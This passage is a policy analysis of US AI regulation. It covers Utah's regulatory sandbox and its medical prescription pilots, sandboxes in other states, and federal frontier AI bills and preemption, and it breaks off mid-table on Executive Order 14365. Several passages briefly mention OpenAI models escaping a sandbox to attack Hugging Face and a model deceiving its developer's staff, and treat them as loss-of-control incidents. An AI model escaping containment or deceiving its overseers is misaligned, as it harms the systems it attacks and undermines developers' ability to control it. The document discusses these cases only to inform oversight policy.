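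Engineers also call an isolated environment for running untrusted software a "sandbox". The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from such a sandbox. Government Technology reports that Arizona has sandboxes where state agencies try out AI with vendors, which sounds closer to the engineers' meaning than to a waiver of the law.

### How Utah's sandbox works

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the office grant a company relief from a rule through a "regulatory mitigation agreement," but the agency that enforces the rule must also sign.

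The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its *Regulatory Relief Process* describe the steps for a medical product:

1. The company tells the office what its product does, who would use it and which Utah rule stands in the way.
2. The office reviews the proposal, then consults outside clinicians and the relevant licensing boards. Most applicants have to revise their proposals several times.
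3. The company provides a demonstration version, which the office attacks to look for failures, along with its insurance policy and customer terms.
4. The parties sign an agreement that sets limits on the product's use, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reporting duties, and names the rules it relaxes.
5. The company runs the test and reports on it, and the office audits the company.
6. When the agreement ends, the relief stops and the ordinary rule applies again.

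To be eligible, a company must show that it has the technical skill, the money and a plan to control the risks. The product must also offer substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement, which is an easy standard to meet. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time, for a maximum of three years. The office can end it at any time, for any reason.

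The relief from regulation can be small. Utah signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement gave the company 30 days to fix the problem if the app had conversations that only a licensed therapist may have. A 2026 amendment also lets the office sign agreements that only clarify how a law applies to a product.

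Utah's statute doesn't list any state laws that the office may never waive. It requires a company to obey every law that its agreement doesn't expressly relax, so patients' right to sue for malpractice depends on the terms officials negotiate. The office says it has preserved that right in every medical pilot, but a future office could decide not to.

At least seven companies had signed agreements by October 2026.

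| Company | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Offers emotional support to teenagers through schools |
| Dentacor | Helps diagnose certain dental conditions |
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines |
| Legion Health | Renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, except controlled substances |
| Nolla Health | Issues first prescriptions for acne treatments |
| August AI | Renews routine prescriptions (not yet started in early October) |
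| Expect Fitness | Designs pelvic floor therapy plans (not yet started in early October) |

All seven agreements are in health care, though the sandbox is open to any regulated field. The office attributes this to the unusually large number of rules in medicine and the wide gap between those rules and what AI can do. None of the agreements concerns the training of a frontier model, and Utah has no frontier AI law for the office to relax.

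### The acne prescription pilot

Nolla Health, a New York company, announced on October 5, 2026 that its app could issue acne prescriptions to adults in Utah. The company says this is the first pilot in which an American state regulator has let AI start a treatment, since earlier pilots only renewed prescriptions a doctor had written. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

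The app can choose only from a short list of approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
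| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or referral | – |

These are the company's terms, and the state's description broadly matches them. Some reports differ. For example, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a single approving physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third.

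To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the app and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027. If Nolla advanced as fast as the terms allow, it would reach the third stage on December 28, 2026 and spend more than nine months of the one-year pilot there. Most of its patients could then receive prescriptions that no doctor had looked at.

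The safety targets suit a low-risk treatment. If none of the n patients in a test has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 500 patients, that is 0.6%. Doctors already know from decades of use that acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so the test doesn't need to rule out much more, but the same result would be weak evidence that a heart drug is safe.

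A 10% sample can also miss mistakes. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random sample would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing all ten. Checking every reported side effect helps, but it won't reveal a patient who got a useless cream and gave up.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla forbids the company from selling patients' data, implying that Utah endorses its product, or using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. According to the office, companies running such pilots must also report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription. California usually gives frontier developers 15 days to report. Utah can ask for more because the company wants something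 in return, and because officials are writing terms for one product instead of a whole industry.

### The doctors' objection

The strongest opposition to Utah's sandbox has come from the state's Medical Licensing Board. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot because they feared the AI would authorize prescription renewals without enough clinical oversight. Dr. Alan Smith, who heads the board, said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports of its launch in January, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot.

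Utah refused to suspend the pilot. Its Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This answered the fear of immediate harm, but not the larger worry about what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal.

The board's complaints seem to have improved the pilot. A working group of board members now reviews proposals with the office. The office removed two medicines from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The original agreement let Doctronic move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of its nearly 200 medicines. The office now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. Other states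 should put doctors on the oversight body from the start, because Utah made these corrections only after patients were using the product.

Doctronic said in July that it expected to switch to automated renewals soon. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that a practitioner was still authorizing every request. The original 12-month term ended in October, so the office has apparently extended it. The office deserves credit for the slow progress, since a company can't advance just by waiting. But it also means that in its first year the pilot tested whether doctors agree with the AI, not whether patients are safe without a doctor's approval.

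### Consumer harm, favoritism and weak evaluation

Critics usually object that sandboxes expose the public to products that the ordinary rules would have kept off the market. Utah replies that relief covers only enforcement by state agencies. Patients can still sue, a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, and the company must either carry insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or be able to pay for them itself. These protections compensate patients after harm happens. Preventing harm depends on the staged supervision, so the last stage, where doctors review only a sample of prescriptions, carries most of the risk.

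Nolla's agreement also protects patients slightly less than the office's summary suggests. The office says patients keep all their traditional legal remedies. The agreement lets people who are "physically harmed" still sue under laws it doesn't waive, except on matters related to the relief it grants. A court might not give this difference much weight, but a state copying the agreement should use the office's broader promise.

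A company could follow its agreement with Utah and still break federal law, because no state can waive review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may be a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

Sandboxes can also favor the companies that officials choose. Each agreement covers one named company, and a rival with the same product must negotiate its own. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, mentions about 40 new proposals, far more than the number of agreements, so officials have a lot of discretion. Their health care advisory group includes a partner at a venture firm along with clinicians and academics. The state says it has no financial interest in any company, and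 it publishes the agreements. It could also publish its reasons for each rejection and bar advisers from judging proposals in which they have a stake.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found that companies in Britain's sandbox for financial technology raised about 15% more capital after joining than similar companies that had not joined. This is among the best evidence that sandboxes help the companies in them, but it does not show whether customers benefit.

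Evaluation is the weakest part of Utah's program. According to the state's presentation, clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other, the AI tends to be too cautious, and most disagreements involve mild risks. These results are encouraging, but the presentation doesn't give the number of cases, and measuring agreement can't detect errors that doctors and the AI both make. A better test would compare patients who use the AI with similar patients who renew through a clinic, and count missed side effects and lapsed prescriptions in both groups. The office has started an outside evaluation, which will be more useful if it includes such a comparison.

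### Do sandboxes lead to better rules?

A sandbox is meant to help legislators learn which rules to change. Utah's office must report its findings to them every year, and *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the program as a way to find out what new rules the state might need.

Utah's clearest success so far is a 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which limits how they use personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The office supported the law and had studied the use of AI in therapy. But the legislature passed it about three months after ElizaChat signed its agreement, too soon for anyone to have learned much from the pilot. The law probably resulted from the office's research, and a state can pay for research without waiving any rules.

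A better test is the draft legislation on AI in medicine that the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published on November 24, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), systems that act before a clinician has properly reviewed their output could operate only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. The draft would put that protection into statute, whereas it now depends on negotiation.

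The draft also defines meaningful review as a licensed provider looking at the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change it. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does checking afterward or giving a clinician too many cases to judge. Under this definition, Nolla's second and third stages would have no meaningful review. The definition is precise enough for other states to borrow, and it directly addresses the medical board's complaint.

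However, Utah wrote the draft before its longest-running prescription pilot had left the first stage, so the draft can't reflect much experience with unsupervised AI. The draft would also allow autonomous systems only under an agreement, which can last at most three years. Unless legislators change one of these rules, a company that had proved its product safe would then have to stop or go back to full review. A sandbox needs a way to turn a successful test into a general rule that every company can use.

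### Texas, Delaware and other states

Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs the sandbox with a new AI council. Any agency that regulates the product must also approve the test. An applicant must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how it will reduce harm, and show that it complies with federal AI law.

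A test can last 36 months, and the department can extend it for good cause. Participants report every quarter on the system's performance, its risks and what users think of it. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies can't punish a participant for breaking a rule that the program has waived.

Unlike Utah, Texas never lets participants get a waiver from certain rules. These are the act's own prohibitions, which include developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, to discriminate unlawfully or to produce sexual images of children. This is a better design, because a company knows from the start which rules can't be waived. But Utah's 12-month terms are better than Texas's 36-month terms, because a product may run on a completely different model after three years, and an annual renewal makes officials check whether the old results still apply.

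Delaware is at an earlier stage. A 2025 resolution directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State to design a sandbox for agentic AI, or systems that carry out tasks on their own. The resolution waived no rules, although Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, counts Delaware among the states that have already created sandbox frameworks. According to the Associated Press story on Doctronic, Wyoming is also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A license would be permanent and open to every qualified company, which would avoid the favoritism of individual agreements, but legislators would have to set its conditions before seeing any test results.

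### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create a federal program that could waive federal rules, which state sandboxes can't do. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would send the application to each agency whose rules the company wanted relaxed. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

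| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI office and the agency that enforces the rule | Technology department and any agency that regulates the product | Federal agencies, with the White House office able to overrule a refusal |
| Maximum length | 3 years, in 12-month terms | 3 years, with extensions for good cause | 10 years, in two-year terms |
| Rules it can relax | Utah's | Texas's, except the act's own prohibitions | Federal agencies' |
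| If an agency doesn't answer | No agreement | No approval | The program treats silence as no objection |

An agency would have 90 days to decide on an application, and silence would count as approval. This rule is meant to stop agencies from blocking applications by ignoring them. That is a real danger, because officials get blamed when a product hurts someone but seldom when one never reaches the market. But an agency is most likely to miss the deadline when an application is complicated and it has few AI specialists, which is when careful review is most needed. A safer rule would make a late agency explain the delay publicly and give it a second, final deadline.

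The White House's power to overrule agencies is a more serious weakness. Under Cruz's bill, experts at the FDA could refuse a waiver and a political office could still grant it, whereas Utah requires a signature from the agency with expertise in the field. Companies with good connections in Washington would gain most, so the charge of favoritism applies more strongly to Cruz's bill than to Utah's program.

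The SANDBOX Act would not change state rules. If Doctronic won a federal waiver, it would still need its agreement with Utah, and a frontier developer with a federal waiver would still have to follow SB 53. Other federal bills would displace state law. The SANDBOX Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Sandboxes alongside frontier laws

A state could sensibly have both a sandbox and a frontier law, because they usually apply to different companies. Suppose a clinic's prescription app runs on another company's frontier model. The sandbox agreement would control how the clinic uses the app. The frontier law would require the model's developer to assess whether it could help someone build a weapon. Relaxing a licensing rule for the clinic wouldn't affect the developer's duties.

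Governor Spencer Cox of Utah evidently sees no conflict. In September 2026, The Salt Lake Tribune reported that he was calling for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports on AI.

A regulatory sandbox and a frontier AI law would undercut each other if the sandbox could waive the frontier law. Utah's statute lets the state's AI office relax any state law that "might impede or interfere with" the use of an AI product. If Utah passed a law like SB 53, a developer could argue that the law's release rules impeded a product and ask for relief. Legislators could prevent this by adding one sentence that bars the sandbox from waiving frontier duties, as Texas did for its own prohibitions. Relief from a catastrophic-risk rule also makes little sense because a sandbox relies on keeping tests small enough that mistakes are tolerable, and a catastrophe such as a pandemic can't be confined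 to the people in a test.

The programs could also share more information with each other. If a developer told California that a model had deceived its staff, officials in Utah would want to know before letting an app built on that model prescribe medication without supervision. SB 53 doesn't mention other states' regulators among those who may receive incident reports. Legislators could add them, under the same confidentiality rules.

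SB 53 contains no sandbox, but it seeks to help smaller developers and researchers through a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law calls for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, which would be established within the University of California if possible, and to deliver a plan by January 1, 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

CalCompute would address the cost of computing, which is a bigger obstacle for small developers than SB 53's light duties. It is unlikely to produce new frontier developers, because training a frontier model costs so much. It may be more valuable for safety research. University scientists with enough computing power could test published models for dangerous abilities and check some of the claims in developers' transparency reports, without depending on free credits from the companies they are checking.

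## Federal frontier AI bills and what they would do to state law

Congress could set a floor, which lets states keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. It could also freeze state AI laws, which would stop states from enforcing certain laws for a fixed number of years, whether or not Congress had replaced them with federal rules. Members of Congress have proposed all three approaches, but Congress has not enacted any of them.

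### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious federal attempt to block state AI laws would have put almost nothing in their place. In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that would have broadly barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

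The Senate's version tied the freeze to federal broadband money. Negotiators then offered to shorten the freeze to five years, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had worked on that compromise, abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

The margin overstates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the freeze's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. But the episode showed how hard it is to pass a freeze that blocks state laws on child safety and hiring software as well as frontier models and gives the public no federal protection in return. Later proposals have mostly covered less state law and offered more federal regulation.

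### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft combines federal duties with a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

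Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as they do in California. They would also need a review every six months by a licensed independent verification organization, which would assess whether they were following the law and whether their safeguards were adequate. California will recognize this kind of auditor but not require developers to use one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the organizations. The US attorney general could sue developers for violations, and so could any state attorney general who opted in.

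Trahan's office says in a Q&A that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The office uses "preempt" for a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and for part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself makes no such distinction. In either case the state could no longer enforce its law, but the frontier laws would have a federal replacement.

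The freeze exempts laws on activities that happen "upon or after" a model's deployment. California requires a transparency report from developers when they release a model, so the state could argue that this requirement stays in force, even if its rules on internal use don't. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect the three frontier laws most, but warns that many other state laws don't separate development from deployment. A chatbot law that required a company to change how it trains its model could count as regulating either one.

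The freeze and the audits would both expire three years after enactment. Trahan's office says the expiry of the freeze would force Congress to stay involved. But if Congress deadlocked, the federal audits would end and the state laws would come back into force, leaving the country without a stable national standard.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier part of the draft and introduced it in July 2026, in the week that OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three levels, each with the duties of the levels below it:

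- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer would also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and file a statement of its owners. This level covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.
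- A very large developer would also hire a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months. The limits are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

The spending test covers some companies that state laws do not. A company with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years is a large developer under this bill but not in California. However, a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so one that had spent $5 billion but had almost no revenue would have only the lightest duties.

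A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the verification organizations. These powers would go well beyond state law, which lets developers choose most of their own commitments.

#### How much risk is acceptable

The verification organization, unlike Illinois's auditors, would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

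Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. The bill doesn't specify who must benefit, so a developer could count its own profits against a risk that falls on everyone else. To prevent this, the under secretary's rules would need to exclude those profits or give them less weight.

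The organization could recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The under secretary could write rules on when correction is mandatory, but the bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that rejects a recommendation. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

#### Emergency orders

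The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of imminent danger. Companies that disobeyed would risk penalties of $10 million a day, and people who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

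A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. Delaying review makes sense if a model is attacking hospitals, but a mistaken order could shut down a business for more than a month before a judge looked at it. In return, the bill protects developers by barring any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

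### What the federal bills copied and added

| Part | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Content of the safety framework | Developer chooses most promises | Federal rules may set minimum standards | Federal rules must set minimum requirements |
| Audit of compliance | Illinois only, yearly | Every six months | Yearly, in nearly the same words as Illinois |
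| Outside judgment of whether safeguards are adequate | None | Large developers, every six months | Very large developers, at least every six months |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Model theft or loss of control that injures nobody | Not reportable on those grounds | Reportable | Reportable |
| Statement of owners | New York and Illinois | None | Required, with a public list of developers |
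| Whistleblower protection in the act | California and Illinois | For reports of breaches of federal law | None |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Emergency orders | None | None | Commerce secretary |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of incident require no harm. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, whether or not the models had deceived the company.

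The FRONTIER Act is weaker than state law in two respects. Its bans on false statements cover only certain documents, such as transparency reports and ownership statements, whereas SB 53 also covers misleading public claims about catastrophic risk made elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act also drops the June draft's whistleblower protection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that employees would have no way to report violations.

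### How far the FRONTIER Act's ceiling reaches

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The ban would have no expiry date. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

The word "new" could cause litigation. If it means obligations that states create after the federal act, California, New York and Illinois could keep theirs, but if it means obligations beyond the federal ones, all three would lose much of their laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the second reading by naming those three laws as the clause's targets, and so does the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them. But courts give more weight to a statute's text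 than to its sponsors' summary, so Congress should remove the word.

It is also unclear whether states could regulate smaller models. California's AB 1 would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The federal bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from models above 10^26, which suggests that California could still regulate models between the two thresholds. But the preemption clause refers to any "AI model", and its part on incident reports uses the undefined term "catastrophic harm". The under secretary could raise the federal threshold but not lower it, so the question will matter more as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation.

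Some stricter state powers might survive even though milder ones would not, because the ban covers only disclosures, audits and incident reports. State orders to shut down a model might survive, although developers could argue that they conflict with the federal emergency power. California's proposed limit on computing for research might also survive, but the monthly reports that would support it probably fall under the ban. SB 53's whistleblower protections should survive because they fall outside the three areas.

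#### A year without rules

The bill's most serious practical defect is its timing. It sets no delay for preemption, so the ban on state enforcement would start on the day of enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the under secretary would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports.

On the sponsors' reading, California would have to stop enforcing the framework duty that has bound developers since January 2026, and nothing would replace it for up to a year. Companies would probably leave their frameworks online, but a company that violated its own framework during that time would face no penalty under either law. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

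### The proposals of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, Trahan announced revisions to her approach. Federal law would become a minimum that states could exceed. Developers would be assigned evaluators and would have to report near misses, and the government could order corrections.

These changes would address several weaknesses in the July bill. An assigned evaluator doesn't have to please a client to win next year's contract. A corrective order would cover the many cases that call for more than a recommendation, which a company can ignore, but aren't emergencies that justify a shutdown. Making federal law a floor would also remove the enforcement gap, because state laws would stay in force while federal officials wrote their rules.

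On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released the outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, so Trahan's approach will have competition (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline can't settle what happens to state laws, since that depends on the exact wording of a preemption clause.

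*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, another proposal from November, would have federal agencies sort AI into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities. More dangerous models would need stronger safeguards, and examiners would work inside the companies. This approach would avoid the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks, but agencies would have to agree within six months on how to measure dangers that specialists still dispute.

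Companies are writing bills too. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The two Senate bills

Blackburn's discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, covers far more than frontier models. It combines a duty of care for AI developers with rules on children's online safety and on digital copies of people's voices and faces. It would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but leave generally applicable state laws in place. Its breadth gives more senators a reason to support it but also gives them more to object to, and a dispute over copyright or online speech could keep the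 frontier rules from passing.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is much narrower. The Energy Department would run a compulsory testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model with alarming results.

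The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no preemption clause. Federal testing would add to the state laws without displacing them, because none of the three states tests models itself.

### What would happen to Illinois's audits

Illinois's yearly audits start on January 1, 2028. Suppose Congress had enacted one of these proposals on July 1, 2027.

| Proposal | Illinois's audit duty | Federal replacement |
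|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Unenforceable until July 2037 | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably unenforceable until July 2030 | Audits every six months, starting by July 2028 and ending in July 2030 |
| FRONTIER Act | Permanently unenforceable, on the sponsors' reading | Yearly audits starting by July 2028, plus licensed assessments of very large developers |
| Trahan's November revisions | Stays in force | Assigned evaluators, in addition to Illinois's auditors |
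| SAFE AI Act outline | Depends on the clause its sponsors write | Depends on the final text |
| Blackburn's draft | Probably unenforceable | No equivalent yearly audit |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Stays in force | Energy Department testing, in addition to Illinois's auditors |

The FRONTIER Act would change little about the audit for most companies, because the bill's sponsors copied Illinois's rules on access, conflicts of interest and the contents of the report. The first audit would start up to six months later. Illinois's attorney general could opt in to receive the redacted reports and sue over violations. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and a weak federal settlement could end it.

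Under the FRONTIER Act, a few companies would no longer have to be audited. For example, a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois, but the Act would not require one and would stop Illinois from doing so.

### What Washington has in place of a statute

In March 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had called for. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but to let states protect children, decide where data centers go and control their own use of AI. It also advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

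The FRONTIER Act would give the White House much of the preemption it wants, but it would also create an office to license evaluators and write binding standards. It is uncertain whether Trump would accept such an office in exchange for preemption. His administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary. In early June 2026, Trump issued an executive order setting up a framework, also voluntary, that gives the government access to new models before their public release so that officials can check them for national security and cybersecurity risks. No state has access to the models themselves.

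Voluntary testing has two main weaknesses. A developer can withdraw, and is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor. The framework is also built around public release, and a check just before release can't prevent an accident during internal testing. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

CAISI also has little money. Its current budget is $15 million a year, according to Trahan's office. The June draft would have authorized $100 million, with higher pay for technical experts. Congress could provide that money without settling the dispute over preemption, and doing so would improve federal testing under any of these bills.

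### One national rule or a floor

Trahan and Obernolte argued in July that developers need a single standard. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform rules with "a fifty-state patchwork". Only three states have frontier laws, and those laws are nearly identical, so the phrase exaggerates the present problem.

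The argument will get stronger if other states pass the bills now before them. A developer could then face yearly audits in Illinois, evaluations every four months in Massachusetts and state-assigned evaluators in California. Each team would need access to sensitive records, and some would also need access to the models. Every extra person with access makes a leak or theft more likely, so three sets of evaluators could reduce security while adding little to what the first set found. States could avoid some of this by accepting one another's evaluations, but nothing requires them to.

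Supporters of a federal floor object that Congress is slow. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a floor that lets states go further, in a September letter published by ARI (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission also found the June draft inadequate.

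States have so far acted faster than Congress. Illinois passed compulsory audits within nine months of California's decision to drop them. California legislators introduced bills in response to the Hugging Face attack less than five months after it happened. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the act, wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models. Congress still hadn't passed the bill by the November election.

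A permanent ceiling would also make public safety depend on how seriously one administration took the law. Trahan's office responds that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so the federal government wouldn't be a single point of failure. That answers only part of the concern, because state officials could sue a company for breaking a federal standard but couldn't raise a standard that the under secretary set too low.

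Not all safety and consumer groups insist on a floor. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though she still wanted improvements.

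A ceiling would also give developers more reason to support a federal bill than a pure floor would, because they accept federal duties partly to escape state ones. A reasonable compromise would displace a state duty only where an equal or stronger federal duty was already in force, and only for the companies that the federal duty covered. Developers would avoid duplicate audits, and companies below a federal spending threshold would keep their existing state duties.

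### What may change in January 2027

The House bills and both Senate proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

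Democrats will control the House, so their committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings and votes. That improves the chances of Trahan's new floor, makes a broad freeze on state laws very unlikely, and weakens the position of Obernolte, a Republican.

But Democrats can't enact a floor alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need Republican votes, and probably the signature of Trump, whose White House has asked for preemption. Republicans will also need Democratic votes to enact a ceiling. A bill with strong federal duties and narrow preemption has the best chance of being enacted. If the two parties can't agree on one, the state laws will remain the country's main binding rules on frontier AI.

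## Executive orders, lawsuits and constitutional limits on state AI law

Even if Congress does nothing, a court can strike down a state AI law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, or the state's legislature can repeal it under pressure. President Trump's administration has pursued both routes since he signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complains that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, push companies to build ideological bias into models and sometimes regulate beyond state borders.

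### What the order did

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, as do regulations that Congress authorized an agency to make. Executive orders don't do this on their own, according to *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt. The order therefore didn't stop SB 53 from taking effect weeks later, and developers had to obey it.

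Trump instead gave several parts of the government work to do.

| Task | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently no list |
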